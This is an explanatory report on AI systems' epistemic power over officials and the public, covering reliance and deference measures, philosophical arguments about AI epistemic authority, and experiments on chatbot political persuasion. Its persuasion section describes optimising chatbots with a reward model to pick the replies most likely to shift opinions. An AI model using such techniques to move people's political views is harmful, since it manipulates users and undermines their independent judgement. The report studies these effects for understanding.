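# Epistemic power of AI systems over policy, legal judgement and public opinion

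## What epistemic power means and how it is measured

Epistemic power is the ability to influence what other people believe, and to raise or lower the influence of other people's claims. The term belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how social interactions and institutions affect knowledge and belief. Philosophers developed the concept to describe people such as teachers, professors and celebrities, and researchers have since extended it to AI systems. It also applies to many older automated tools, because officials, judges and citizens often have no practical way to check the claims they receive from either these tools or AI systems.

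The systems vary widely. A risk assessment instrument uses recorded facts about a person to score the likelihood of some outcome, such as missing a court date. Automated eligibility and debt systems apply rules to government records to calculate whether someone qualifies for a payment or has to return one. Some of these do little more than arithmetic. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, is trained on text to produce text. Its output can include hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place.

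### A definition written for people

*Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* (Archer, Cawston and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic power as the ability to influence what people think, believe and know, and the ability "to enable and disable others from exerting epistemic influence". A teacher uses the first ability when she explains fractions, and the second when she praises a pupil's mathematics and the rest of the class starts to believe that pupil's answers. Someone who successfully denounces a news outlet as fake also uses the second ability, by reducing the outlet's influence.

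The second half of the definition matters a great deal with machines, though it is easy to overlook. When a benefits office trusts a database match over a claimant's own account of her earnings, it does not change her beliefs, but it stops giving weight to her word. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives the same kind of example with credit scoring, where the models define who is financially trustworthy.

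Epistemic power is not bad in itself, and almost everyone has some. Archer and colleagues trace it partly to perceived credibility, which can exceed what a source deserves, and partly to attention. A source that many people consult can bring an idea to their notice, or leave it out, even if its credibility doesn't change. Epistemic power also differs from epistemic authority, which a source has when it is better placed than the person consulting it to know the truth in some domain. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, likewise separate authority from institutional position, because authority needs reasons that justify deferring to it. A source can have power or authority without the other. For example, a badly built score that every clerk obeys has power without authority.

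Archer and colleagues wrote that "a person has epistemic power", but a scoring tool is not a person and has no view about whom to believe. One response is to widen the class of agents to include increasingly autonomous AI systems, as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) does. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) looks instead at how power is distributed. It argues that when a small number of systems mediate how large populations form beliefs, design choices and training data gain disproportionate influence over what those populations believe. It leaves open whether the user, the system or the people who designed or deployed it should be held responsible for that influence. Assigning blame requires an answer, but the measurements below do not, because a change in someone's belief can be observed whoever caused it.

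### Advice, records and answers

Automated claims reach decisions and beliefs by three routes, and each leaves different traces for a researcher to find.

The most studied form is advice to a decision-maker. For example, a housing officer with one flat to give to one of two families sees a priority score of 8 beside one name and 5 beside the other, but remains free to choose either. Many rules for such tools rely on human oversight, which requires that a person can review, override or stop an automated output. *The Digital Gorilla* questions whether this makes the person the decision-maker, because a system that structures the available choices can fill that role even when a human formally has the final say.

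A claim can also enter an official record. Suppose a school's card reader fails and the software marks a pupil absent. Months later, a welfare officer copies the absence into a report, which a second official reads. Nobody has weighed a recommendation, but the pupil's mother, who drove him to school that day, now has to dispute the record.

AI systems also answer citizens directly. A tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may raise the rent in the middle of a lease, reads that he may, and pays the increase. No official is involved, and nobody else sees the exchange. It may also change her opinion of rent control and influence how she votes.

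### Influence, persuasion, reliance and deference

Influence is the broadest of these terms and covers any effect a claim has on what someone believes, does or thinks about. Persuasion is a change of opinion caused by a message, whether through evidence, argument or charm. Reliance means acting on a system's output. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system they think little of. High ratings on a trust questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that people follow the right advice.

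Deference is a narrower concept. It means adopting a claim because of who or what made it, without weighing the reasons for it. If someone reads a chatbot's case for a carbon tax, checks the figures and changes her mind, she has been persuaded without deferring. A patient who takes two tablets because the pharmacist said to has deferred, and sensibly. Whether and when a machine deserves the same deference is a separate philosophical dispute.

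A person defers uncritically when they would have accepted a claim even if it had been wrong in a way they could have detected. For example, a clerk might copy a correct total from a spreadsheet without adding up the column. His deference is uncritical if he would also have copied a total ten times too large, but not if that figure would have made him stop.

This is why uncritical deference differs from overreliance. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. A person can overrely without being careless if nobody in her position could have seen the error. She can also defer uncritically for years without overrelying if the system happens to be correct. Only a test with detectable errors can reveal uncritical deference, so *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists controlled studies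 with planted errors among the tools the field needs.

### Why agreement does not prove deference

Suppose an official reviews 100 automated recommendations and her decisions match 90 of them. If 84 would have matched without her seeing the recommendations, the system accounts for a net difference of six, so the 90% agreement rate overstates its influence. A competent official and a competent tool will often agree because they are both working from the same file.

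Ibrahim and colleagues make this criticism of studies that count acceptances. Researchers usually address it by having people answer first, showing them the advice, and then letting them revise. They can then report both the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions people change after seeing the advice, and the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes, in its formal account, that the researcher knows what the person predicted before seeing the advice. Few workplaces routinely produce that kind of data. Researchers can instead give the advice to some people at random and withhold it from others, which measures the average effect but doesn't show which individuals the advice influenced.

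An official who switches to an AI system's conclusion may still be using her own judgement, since the advice may have sent her back to the file, where she found a page she had missed. Officials who don't switch may not have judged independently either, because people can stop looking once the system agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI system's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion.

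### The measures

Studies of political opinion mostly report a shift in percentage points. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtract the control group's mean from the mean of the group that talked to the chatbot. If the means are 54 and 58 respectively, the shift is four points. The control group accounts for people who would have held the opinion anyway. The average does not show how the change is spread, since everyone could have moved by four points or one person in ten by forty. It also does not separate people who found the arguments good from people who took the chatbot's word. Some researchers therefore also measure a conversation's information density, which is the number of checkable factual claims made in it.

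For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A caseworker guesses that a family needs 40 hours of support a month. The software recommends 80, and she settles on 60. Her weight of advice, the fraction of the distance she moved toward the recommendation, is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the software, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

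*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets this weight in terms of perceived precision. If people combine estimates in proportion to how precise they believe each to be, a weight *w* implies that they regard the advice as *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. At a weight of 0.5, the caseworker treats the software's advice as equally precise, and at 0.8 she treats it as four times as precise. At a weight of one the ratio is unbounded, which means she treats her own estimate as worthless next to the advice.

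The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it is unstable when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final estimate of 45 give a weight of 5. People also sometimes move away from advice, which gives a negative weight. *GPT has become financially literate* follows the common practice of setting values outside the range to the nearest limit. More important for this report, a weight of 0.5 is neither good nor bad in itself. If the family needed 80 hours, the caseworker gave the advice too little weight, and if it needed 40, she should have given it none.

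To judge that, one needs to know whether the advice was right. The simplest scheme has four cells:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Researchers often add the two correct cells together and call the total appropriate reliance, but this total can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the system was right on 75% of trials, so accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% among participants who saw only the system's overall advice to 66.9% among those who also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. Participants who saw the additional information were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They scored higher because they followed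 more of the advice, and the system was usually right. Rejecting advice is not a good sign in itself either, since participants who overrode the system were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Recording the person's first answer turns the four cells into eight, and Raees and Papangelis set them all out. In half of them, the person and the system agreed from the start. Many newer studies drop these cases and keep only the disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures for the cases that remain. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began wrong and received right advice changed her answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who began right and received wrong advice kept hers. A participant who accepts 12 of 20 good corrections and rejects 7 of 10 bad ones scores 0.6 and 0.7. Following advice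 indiscriminately cannot raise both scores at once.

All these measures grade people by results, which can be unfair. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following it was a sensible policy. A driver who follows a navigation system that is right 99 times in 100 is not being foolish on the one trip when it is wrong, but that trip still counts as overreliance in the table.

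Measures that compare a user's acceptance or rejection of AI output with the right answer are hard to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the output. A user may adopt the chatbot's framing of a problem but reject its recommendation, or keep one paragraph of four. Many questions that people bring to chatbots also have no agreed right answer. The researchers propose tracking how much of the output people adopt as a conversation goes on, and whether they click through to the sources.

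### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction is a commission error, and overlooking a misspelling because the program did not underline it is an omission error. Weight of advice cannot measure omission errors of this kind because the system gave no advice.

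Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. It produces underreliance, which can do real harm, as automation bias can, because people reject the algorithm's advice even when it is better. Not all experiments find this aversion, and in some, people prefer the algorithm's advice to a human's.

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow automated advice mainly when it confirms what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc name it alongside automation bias in the title of a 2023 article on public-sector decisions. An official who does this will often agree with the system but rarely defer to it, and the system's advice will make her existing opinion look like an independent finding.

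### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish when deference would be justified, but not how often people defer. Laboratory experiments can show that advice caused a change, because they randomly assign who receives it, but their participants are seldom the people one wants to know about. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were lay users or crowd workers, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI system. Field trials observe real officials making decisions with real consequences, though usually with one tool in one place. Court judgments and official inquiries can trace a false claim from the machine to the person it harmed, but they cannot show how often this happens, because errors that nobody noticed are not recorded. Surveys find out who says they use these systems and for what, though people may not know what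 changed their minds. Audits, in which researchers put questions to a system and grade the output, measure how often it is wrong, but not whether anyone believed it. Estimating total harm would require an error rate from an audit, an acceptance rate from an experiment or trial and a number of users from a survey. Multiplying them makes sense only if all three concern the same system and similar people.

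## Arguments about when to defer to a machine

People defer to doctors, accountants and tide tables every day, and they are usually right to. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can deserve the same deference and, if one does, how much of their own judgement people should give up.

### The case for artificial epistemic authorities

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems plausibly qualify as epistemic authorities, which he calls artificial epistemic authorities. His argument has roughly four steps:

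1. A source is an epistemic authority for someone in a given domain if it is in a much better position than she is to find the truth there, if it can help her find it, and if she correctly believes this about it.
2. A source can meet that description without having beliefs or intending to tell anyone anything.
3. Some AI systems are in a much better position than their users in some domains, because they make fewer errors.
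4. Those systems help their users, for instance by supplying diagnoses or estimates of financial risk, and the users can learn this from the systems' track records.

If all four hold, some AI systems are authorities for some people in some domains. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) makes authority relative to a person, a subject and a time, and also requires a substantial gap between the source and the person. A source that is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A system could therefore be an authority for a new clerk but not for her supervisor.

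Most philosophical objections are to the second step. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands more than a novice, and something without beliefs cannot know anything. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) summarises three responses that Rico Hauswald discussed in a 2025 article: deny that LLMs are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald takes the third option, defining deference to something as treating facts about it as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. An LLM's outputs can be such signs if they are reliably related to the truth.

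Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is far too broad. It would make a tree's rings an epistemic authority because they reliably indicate the tree's age. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that accurate AI systems have genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics (IBME), they allow AI systems only a weak form of authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi also argues that the outputs of LLMs deserve no epistemic respect if LLMs are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for its truth, or if they cannot take responsibility for those outputs.

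But the tree-ring example also counts against the critics. A forester who counts 90 rings should believe that the tree is about 90 years old, whatever philosophers call the rings. Similarly, an official making a decision mainly needs to know how reliable the output is. Bell suggests setting the definitions aside and asking what one should do if a human adviser had the same properties as the system, unless some relevant difference makes the comparison invalid. Choosing between two systems that one cannot evaluate then resembles choosing between two experts. One can look at their track records, whether other sources agree with them, and whose interests may have biased them.

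The third step is an empirical claim. Lange thinks few current systems qualify, because a system must show sustained accuracy in its domain and give users a way to notice when it fails. Narrow medical-imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical validation. A chatbot that answers questions on many subjects, from tenancy law to tax, would have to show sustained accuracy in each one.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

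Suppose an official has to decide whether a firm that claimed a grant was trading in March. She has visited the premises and thinks it was. A system that analyses tax and bank records classifies the firm as not trading. Preemption is the view that she should adopt the system's answer and let it replace her own reasons. On the total evidence view, she should treat the answer as one reason among others, though perhaps a very strong one.

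The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed preemption as an account of human authority, drawing on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her main argument is based on track records. If an official always follows an authority that makes fewer mistakes than she does, then, in Raz's words, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Whenever she prefers her own answer to the authority's, she is relying on the less accurate of the two.

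Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that learning an authority's view typically gives a layperson reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and done it better. On this view, if a specialist has studied the same scan as a patient, the patient's own reading of it should stop counting. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, accordingly argues that laypeople should not use their own reasons from within a subject against an expert's testimony. Jäger reports that Grundmann still lets them reject a supposed authority if other authorities disagree, if it makes logical mistakes, or if its claims have implications that other disciplines show to be false. Zagzebski also accepts that authorities can go wrong, and gives the example of a once-sensible doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day.

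Constantin and Grundmann's argument is weaker when the authority is a machine, because it depends on the authority having considered the layperson's evidence. That can be uncertain even with human authorities. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him that 5,500 was enough, changed the route and would not explain why. Bocheński obeyed without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. The official in the grant office, by contrast, may know that the system uses only tax and bank records and so has not considered her visit.

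### Opacity, entrenchment and missing signs of failure

Lange argues that AI systems aggravate several familiar problems with preemption, including one that comes from opacity. Users often cannot see what a system took into account, and its general success encourages them to assume that it took account of everything. They may then discard good reasons that the system did not take into account. If the system gives a verdict without reasons, they also lose their own grounds for belief without gaining new ones. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features most influenced it, and stops thinking through the case herself.

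A defender of preemption can reply that patients rarely follow a human specialist's reasoning either. Lange answers that others can partly reconstruct human experts' reasoning because the experts share a framework, but this helps other specialists more than patients. Opacity is therefore a stronger objection when the user is a professional who could have assessed the reasons. Some critics of preemption, including Jäger, accept that it can be appropriate for someone who knows nothing about a subject and has a source known to be highly reliable.

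Jennifer Lackey raised the problem of entrenchment in human communities. Someone brought up among extremists will choose extremist authorities, and if she follows preemption, she will set aside the reasons that might have led her out of extremism. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities at all, because they are not in a better position to find the truth, but he concedes that this does not help people who choose badly. Lange thinks AI systems make the problem worse when they select what users see, which can include the material users need to judge those systems. This worry is serious for a chatbot or news feed that someone uses all day, but much less so for the grant-checking tool, because auditors can compare its outputs with what inspectors later find.

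People also tend to show signs of being wrong, such as hesitating, contradicting themselves or ignoring the standards of their profession. Lange claims that AI systems lack such clear markers of failure. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) explains that people use fluency and confidence as rough guides to credibility, and that LLM outputs often have both even when they are wrong. In a mock-trial study that the paper cites, jurors judged more confident witnesses to be more credible and more expert. In later research on eyewitnesses, participants began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. This suggests that feedback could help, but an official who never learns which of her decisions were wrong doesn't get any. Lange's claim is too strong if it covers every system, since some classifiers report a probability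 with each output and chatbots sometimes express doubt. These signals help only if the systems express more doubt when they are wrong, which researchers can measure.

Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system that qualifies as an authority, but to withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
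- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but in practice it looks more like preemption with exceptions. When none of the conditions applies, the user follows the system, and the rule does not specify how to weigh the system's answer against her own.

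### A worked example

Suppose the official is right about 70% of firms and the system about 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one gives no clue about whether the other is mistaken. On a yes-or-no question, if they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the system are:

(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.15 × 0.70) = 0.255 / 0.105 ≈ 2.4 to 1

This is a probability of about 71%. Out of 1,000 firms, the two would disagree on 360, and the system would be right on 255 of those. Both views therefore recommend that the official follow the system, but they differ on how confident she should be. If she preempts, she is 85% confident every time. If she weighs the evidence, she is 71% confident when she would have answered differently and 93% confident when she would have given the same answer. This fits Katherine Dormandy's argument, reported by Jäger, that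 an authority's view and a good independent reason together support a conclusion better than the authority's view alone. The difference is useful if the official can send an inspector to the doubtful cases.

Now suppose a colleague who is right 75% of the time looks at the file without seeing either answer, and also concludes that the firm was trading. If her errors are independent too, her dissent multiplies the odds in the system's favour by 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. Those odds fall to about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 45%. The two officials are now slightly more likely to be right than the system, though each is less accurate. Several weaker sources can therefore outweigh a stronger one if their errors are independent. Lange's exception for "comparably reliable" authorities looks too narrow because it might not cover this colleague.

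The type of case matters too. Suppose the firm is a market stall that takes mostly cash, and the system is right about only 60% of such firms while the official is still right about 70%. The odds that the system is right become (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.70), or about 0.64 to 1, which is a probability of 39% even without the colleague. The system can have this weakness and still average 85% accuracy. If one firm in five is of this kind, it only needs to be right about 91% of the others to reach that average.

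To use this information, the official must recognise that the case is unusual and know how the system performs on cases like it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a related tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. In the grant office, someone would have to break down the system's errors by type of firm before the official could tell which types it is an authority on.

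Independence is also a demanding assumption, because an official and a system that rely on the same bank records will make some of the same mistakes. Suppose they are both wrong about the same 10% of firms, instead of the 4.5% that independence implies. When they agree, the answer is right 87% of the time, barely better than the system alone. When they disagree, the system is right 80% of the time, so shared errors strengthen the case for following it in a dispute. A colleague who reads the official's note before answering also adds less than the calculation suggests.

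The best defence of preemption is that weighing evidence helps only people who do it well. An ideal combination of the two officials' judgements and the system's would raise accuracy from 85% to 86.5%, if their errors were independent. If one official worked alone and overrode the system in a random third of their disagreements, accuracy would fall to 80%. Her overrides improve accuracy only if she is right in more than half of them, but she is right in only 29% of all disagreements. In the experiment described earlier, participants who overrode the AI system were right in well under half of those cases.

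The total evidence view therefore better describes what a perfectly careful person should believe, but someone who cannot tell her good hunches from her bad ones may do better to defer every time. Lange's conditions are a reasonable compromise, because it is easier to check a short list of specific grounds for doubt than to weigh all the evidence.

### When everyone relies on the same system

Advice that is good for each person can be bad for a group. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority decision is right 89.6% of the time:

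0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If all three reviewers copy a system that is 85% accurate, each improves by five percentage points, but the panel's accuracy falls to 85%. Its errors also become harder to spot. Out of 1,000 cases, the independent panel gets 104 wrong, and one reviewer dissents in 96 of those. The copying panel gets 150 wrong, all unanimously.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on systems that share training data or components. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. They showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Monoculture can also make a person more likely to be rejected everywhere. Suppose a creditworthy borrower needs a loan from any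 one of three lenders. If each lender independently makes the mistake of refusing 20% of such borrowers, the chance that all three refuse her is less than 1%. If they share a system that wrongly refuses 15%, the chance is 15%.

A shared system does harm when it replaces independent opinions, but in practice human reviewers are seldom independent, because they may have the same training, read the same file and share the same prejudices. If the three reviewers always made the same mistakes, their panel would be only 80% accurate, and copying the system would improve it. A panel can also use the system without copying it, by giving it the third vote. If the two human reviewers make independent errors and decide before they see the output, the majority is right 91.2% of the time.

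A similar concern about public opinion is belief homogenisation, in which people's beliefs become more alike because they get their answers from the same few systems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that search engines return a list of documents, whereas chatbots merge many sources into one answer. Readers may then not notice that the sources disagree. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites early research suggesting that AI models influence people's vocabulary and political beliefs, though using the same words is weak evidence of holding the same opinions.

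When more people share a belief, fewer are left who would notice if it were false, though agreement does no harm in itself if the belief is true. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* makes a similar argument about misinformation. It warns that relying mainly on AI or expert consensus to resist false claims risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, and it favours having many human intermediaries contest claims. A drawback of open contestation is that it gives false claims a hearing.

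### Having an answer without having judged

The remaining arguments hold that accuracy is not enough to justify deference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a new tax will raise rents and reads a correct, well-written paragraph. She feels she understands the issue, but she could not say what evidence would count against the answer. They think this is harmful even if the answer is accurate. They distinguish epistemia from automation bias because, in their view, automation bias presupposes a source that could in principle deserve trust, and an LLM has no internal means of forming or revising beliefs.

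One reply is that the objection applies to most of what people know. A cook who looks up a safe temperature for chicken has not evaluated the microbiology, and nobody thinks she should. Zagzebski describes much deference to authority as a "strategy for intellectual economy". The cook can still use her judgement to choose a reliable source. A source can also deserve reliance without having beliefs, as the tree rings do. The claim that LLMs merely continue patterns of words describes how they work, but it cannot establish how often their answers are right.

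The objection has more force where the purpose is understanding. Jäger observes that good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, rather than swap those reasons for the teacher's conclusion. A judge who has to write an opinion and a voter who wants to argue with her neighbours also need more than the right result. But a chatbot can supply reasons and counterarguments when asked, so whether it replaces people's judgement or exercises it depends partly on how they use it.

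### Loss of expertise

Lange also considers the worry that specialists who constantly defer to a system will lose their skills, and with them the ability to notice when it is wrong. In the worked example, even a small decline would change the result. The two dissenting officials, with accuracies of 70% and 75%, narrowly outweighed the system. If each official's accuracy fell by five percentage points, the system would be right 57% of the time when they both disagreed with it, and their joint dissent would no longer justify overriding it.

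Lange thinks his account reduces the problem because people have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This gives human oversight a purpose beyond accountability, since a person may notice evidence that the system lacks. However, if exceptions are rare, an official who defers by default will get little practice at working through a whole case herself, even if she stays alert.

Losing a skill sometimes matters little. Few people regret that accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators are reliable and nearly always available. The loss matters more if the system can fail, or if its users need the skill to recognise unusual cases. Organisations could preserve the skill by having staff decide a sample of cases before they see the system's output, which would also show whether their accuracy was falling. Philosophical argument cannot establish how quickly skills decline,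 or whether such practice would be enough.

### Being believed less than one should be

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Automated systems can contribute to this. An official may believe bank records over a stallholder who says she was trading in March, and people have suffered serious harm when a computer record was believed over them. Bell gives the example of a system that gives too little weight to inputs expressed in the idioms of marginalised groups.

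Bye and Kuhlmann apply related ideas to people who form attachments to chatbots. OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom objected. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions and commentators treated these users' accounts as signs of dependency instead of listening to what they said they were losing. Any disagreement could then count as further proof that the users were confused. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that chatbots can cause serious harm, but they want institutions to justify discounting someone's testimony before doing so.

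Believing a record over a person is not always unjust. The stallholder has a financial interest in the answer, and the records may be more accurate than most claimants. A system can also help someone whom a prejudiced official would have disbelieved. An official's honest mistake, made without prejudice, may not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

This reply justifies trusting the system only if the system is reliable for people like the stallholder. Her trade leaves few bank records, so an official who assumes that the average accuracy of 85% holds in her case gives the system too much credibility and her too little. She also has evidence that the system did not use, such as handwritten receipts, which is one of Lange's grounds for withholding deference. The official should at least hear that evidence before deciding whether to accept the system's result.

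### Reasons for public decisions

Even if the official has good grounds for believing the system, she may still owe the stallholder an explanation. According to the argument from public justification, public bodies should give people reasons they can understand and contest, because these bodies exercise power over people who cannot go elsewhere. "The system is right about 85% of firms" may support a belief that the stallholder wasn't trading, but it doesn't identify anything about her stall that she could dispute. In a related argument, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

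One reply is that a public body can justify the procedure instead of each output. Drivers can accept a breath test as fair without understanding its chemistry, provided they can challenge how the police used the device or whether it was working properly. A grant office could publish its system's error rates and show that unaided officials make more mistakes. Human explanations are imperfect too, since an official may give reasons that played no part in her decision. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that people can have epistemic trust in AI-based science without full transparency. That argument is about what to believe, but a public body also has to justify how it treats people.

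Published error rates could justify using the system, but they would not explain why the office refused the stallholder's grant. An official could explain the refusal by using the system to find evidence and then stating the reason herself. If the official writes that the bank records show no sales in March, the stallholder can reply with her receipts. If the official cannot find such a reason, the system's classification may justify an inspection but is a poor basis for a refusal.

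## Experiments on political opinion

AI systems can change people's minds, whether or not people should believe what the systems claim. In most experiments on political opinion, researchers ask people for their views before and after an AI system argues for one side, then report the percentage-point shift relative to a control group.

### From written messages to conversations

Early studies tested short texts. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes research in which messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI LLM, raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2–4% on average. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that such messages changed attitudes. Their three experiments had 4,829 participants and covered polarised issues, such as an assault weapons ban.

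In a conversation, the system can also respond to what a person says. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest study of such conversations, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues, instructing each model to argue for a particular position. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages and could exchange up to ten.

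Participants who read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, moved 6.1 points toward its position on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who talked to GPT-4o moved 2.94 points more. By these figures, conversation was about 48% more persuasive than the message, although the paper reports 41%. The gap was similar for GPT-4.5, where participants moved 6.9 points after reading the message and 3.60 points more after a conversation.

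Earlier in 2025, Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their smaller study was less likely to detect a difference of about three points, so the *Science* paper is better evidence on this question.

A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their effect remained, which would be three or four of the original nine points.

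### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Larger models tended to be more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an extra 1.59 points. Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.50 points apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models to be persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts how much each possible reply will change someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. On open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.32 points to an average of 7.3. According to their preprint, it raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about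 six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A campaign with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without getting around the safeguards on a commercial one.

Personalisation made much less difference. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have targeted voters individually in 2016, many people feared that AI systems would find the most persuasive argument for each person. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some conditions the participant's age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one.

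The choice of argument mattered more. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, or sets of instructions. A prompt to supply facts and evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The next best prompt added 1.37 points. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. These methods may still work when people use them, since a chatbot has no personal experiences and its stories about them are less convincing.

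### Comparisons with skilled people

A nine-point shift is easier to interpret when compared with what a good human advocate could achieve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss one of ten UK policy questions in typed messages with either a person or an AI system, without telling them which. The AI systems included models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than those in the *Science* paper. All were instructed to provide information.

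The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Additional shift from AI (points) |
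|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people assessed individually did better than the average AI system.

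The format favoured the AI systems, though. They wrote 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers disabled pasting and did not let the human persuaders type while waiting for an answer, so nobody could prepare a paragraph in advance. Debaters normally speak, and canvassers usually meet people face to face. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a message about an election may be more persuasive when it comes from a friend. The study therefore shows that these AI systems were better than skilled strangers at typed argument, but not that they would be more persuasive than a canvasser talking to someone in person.

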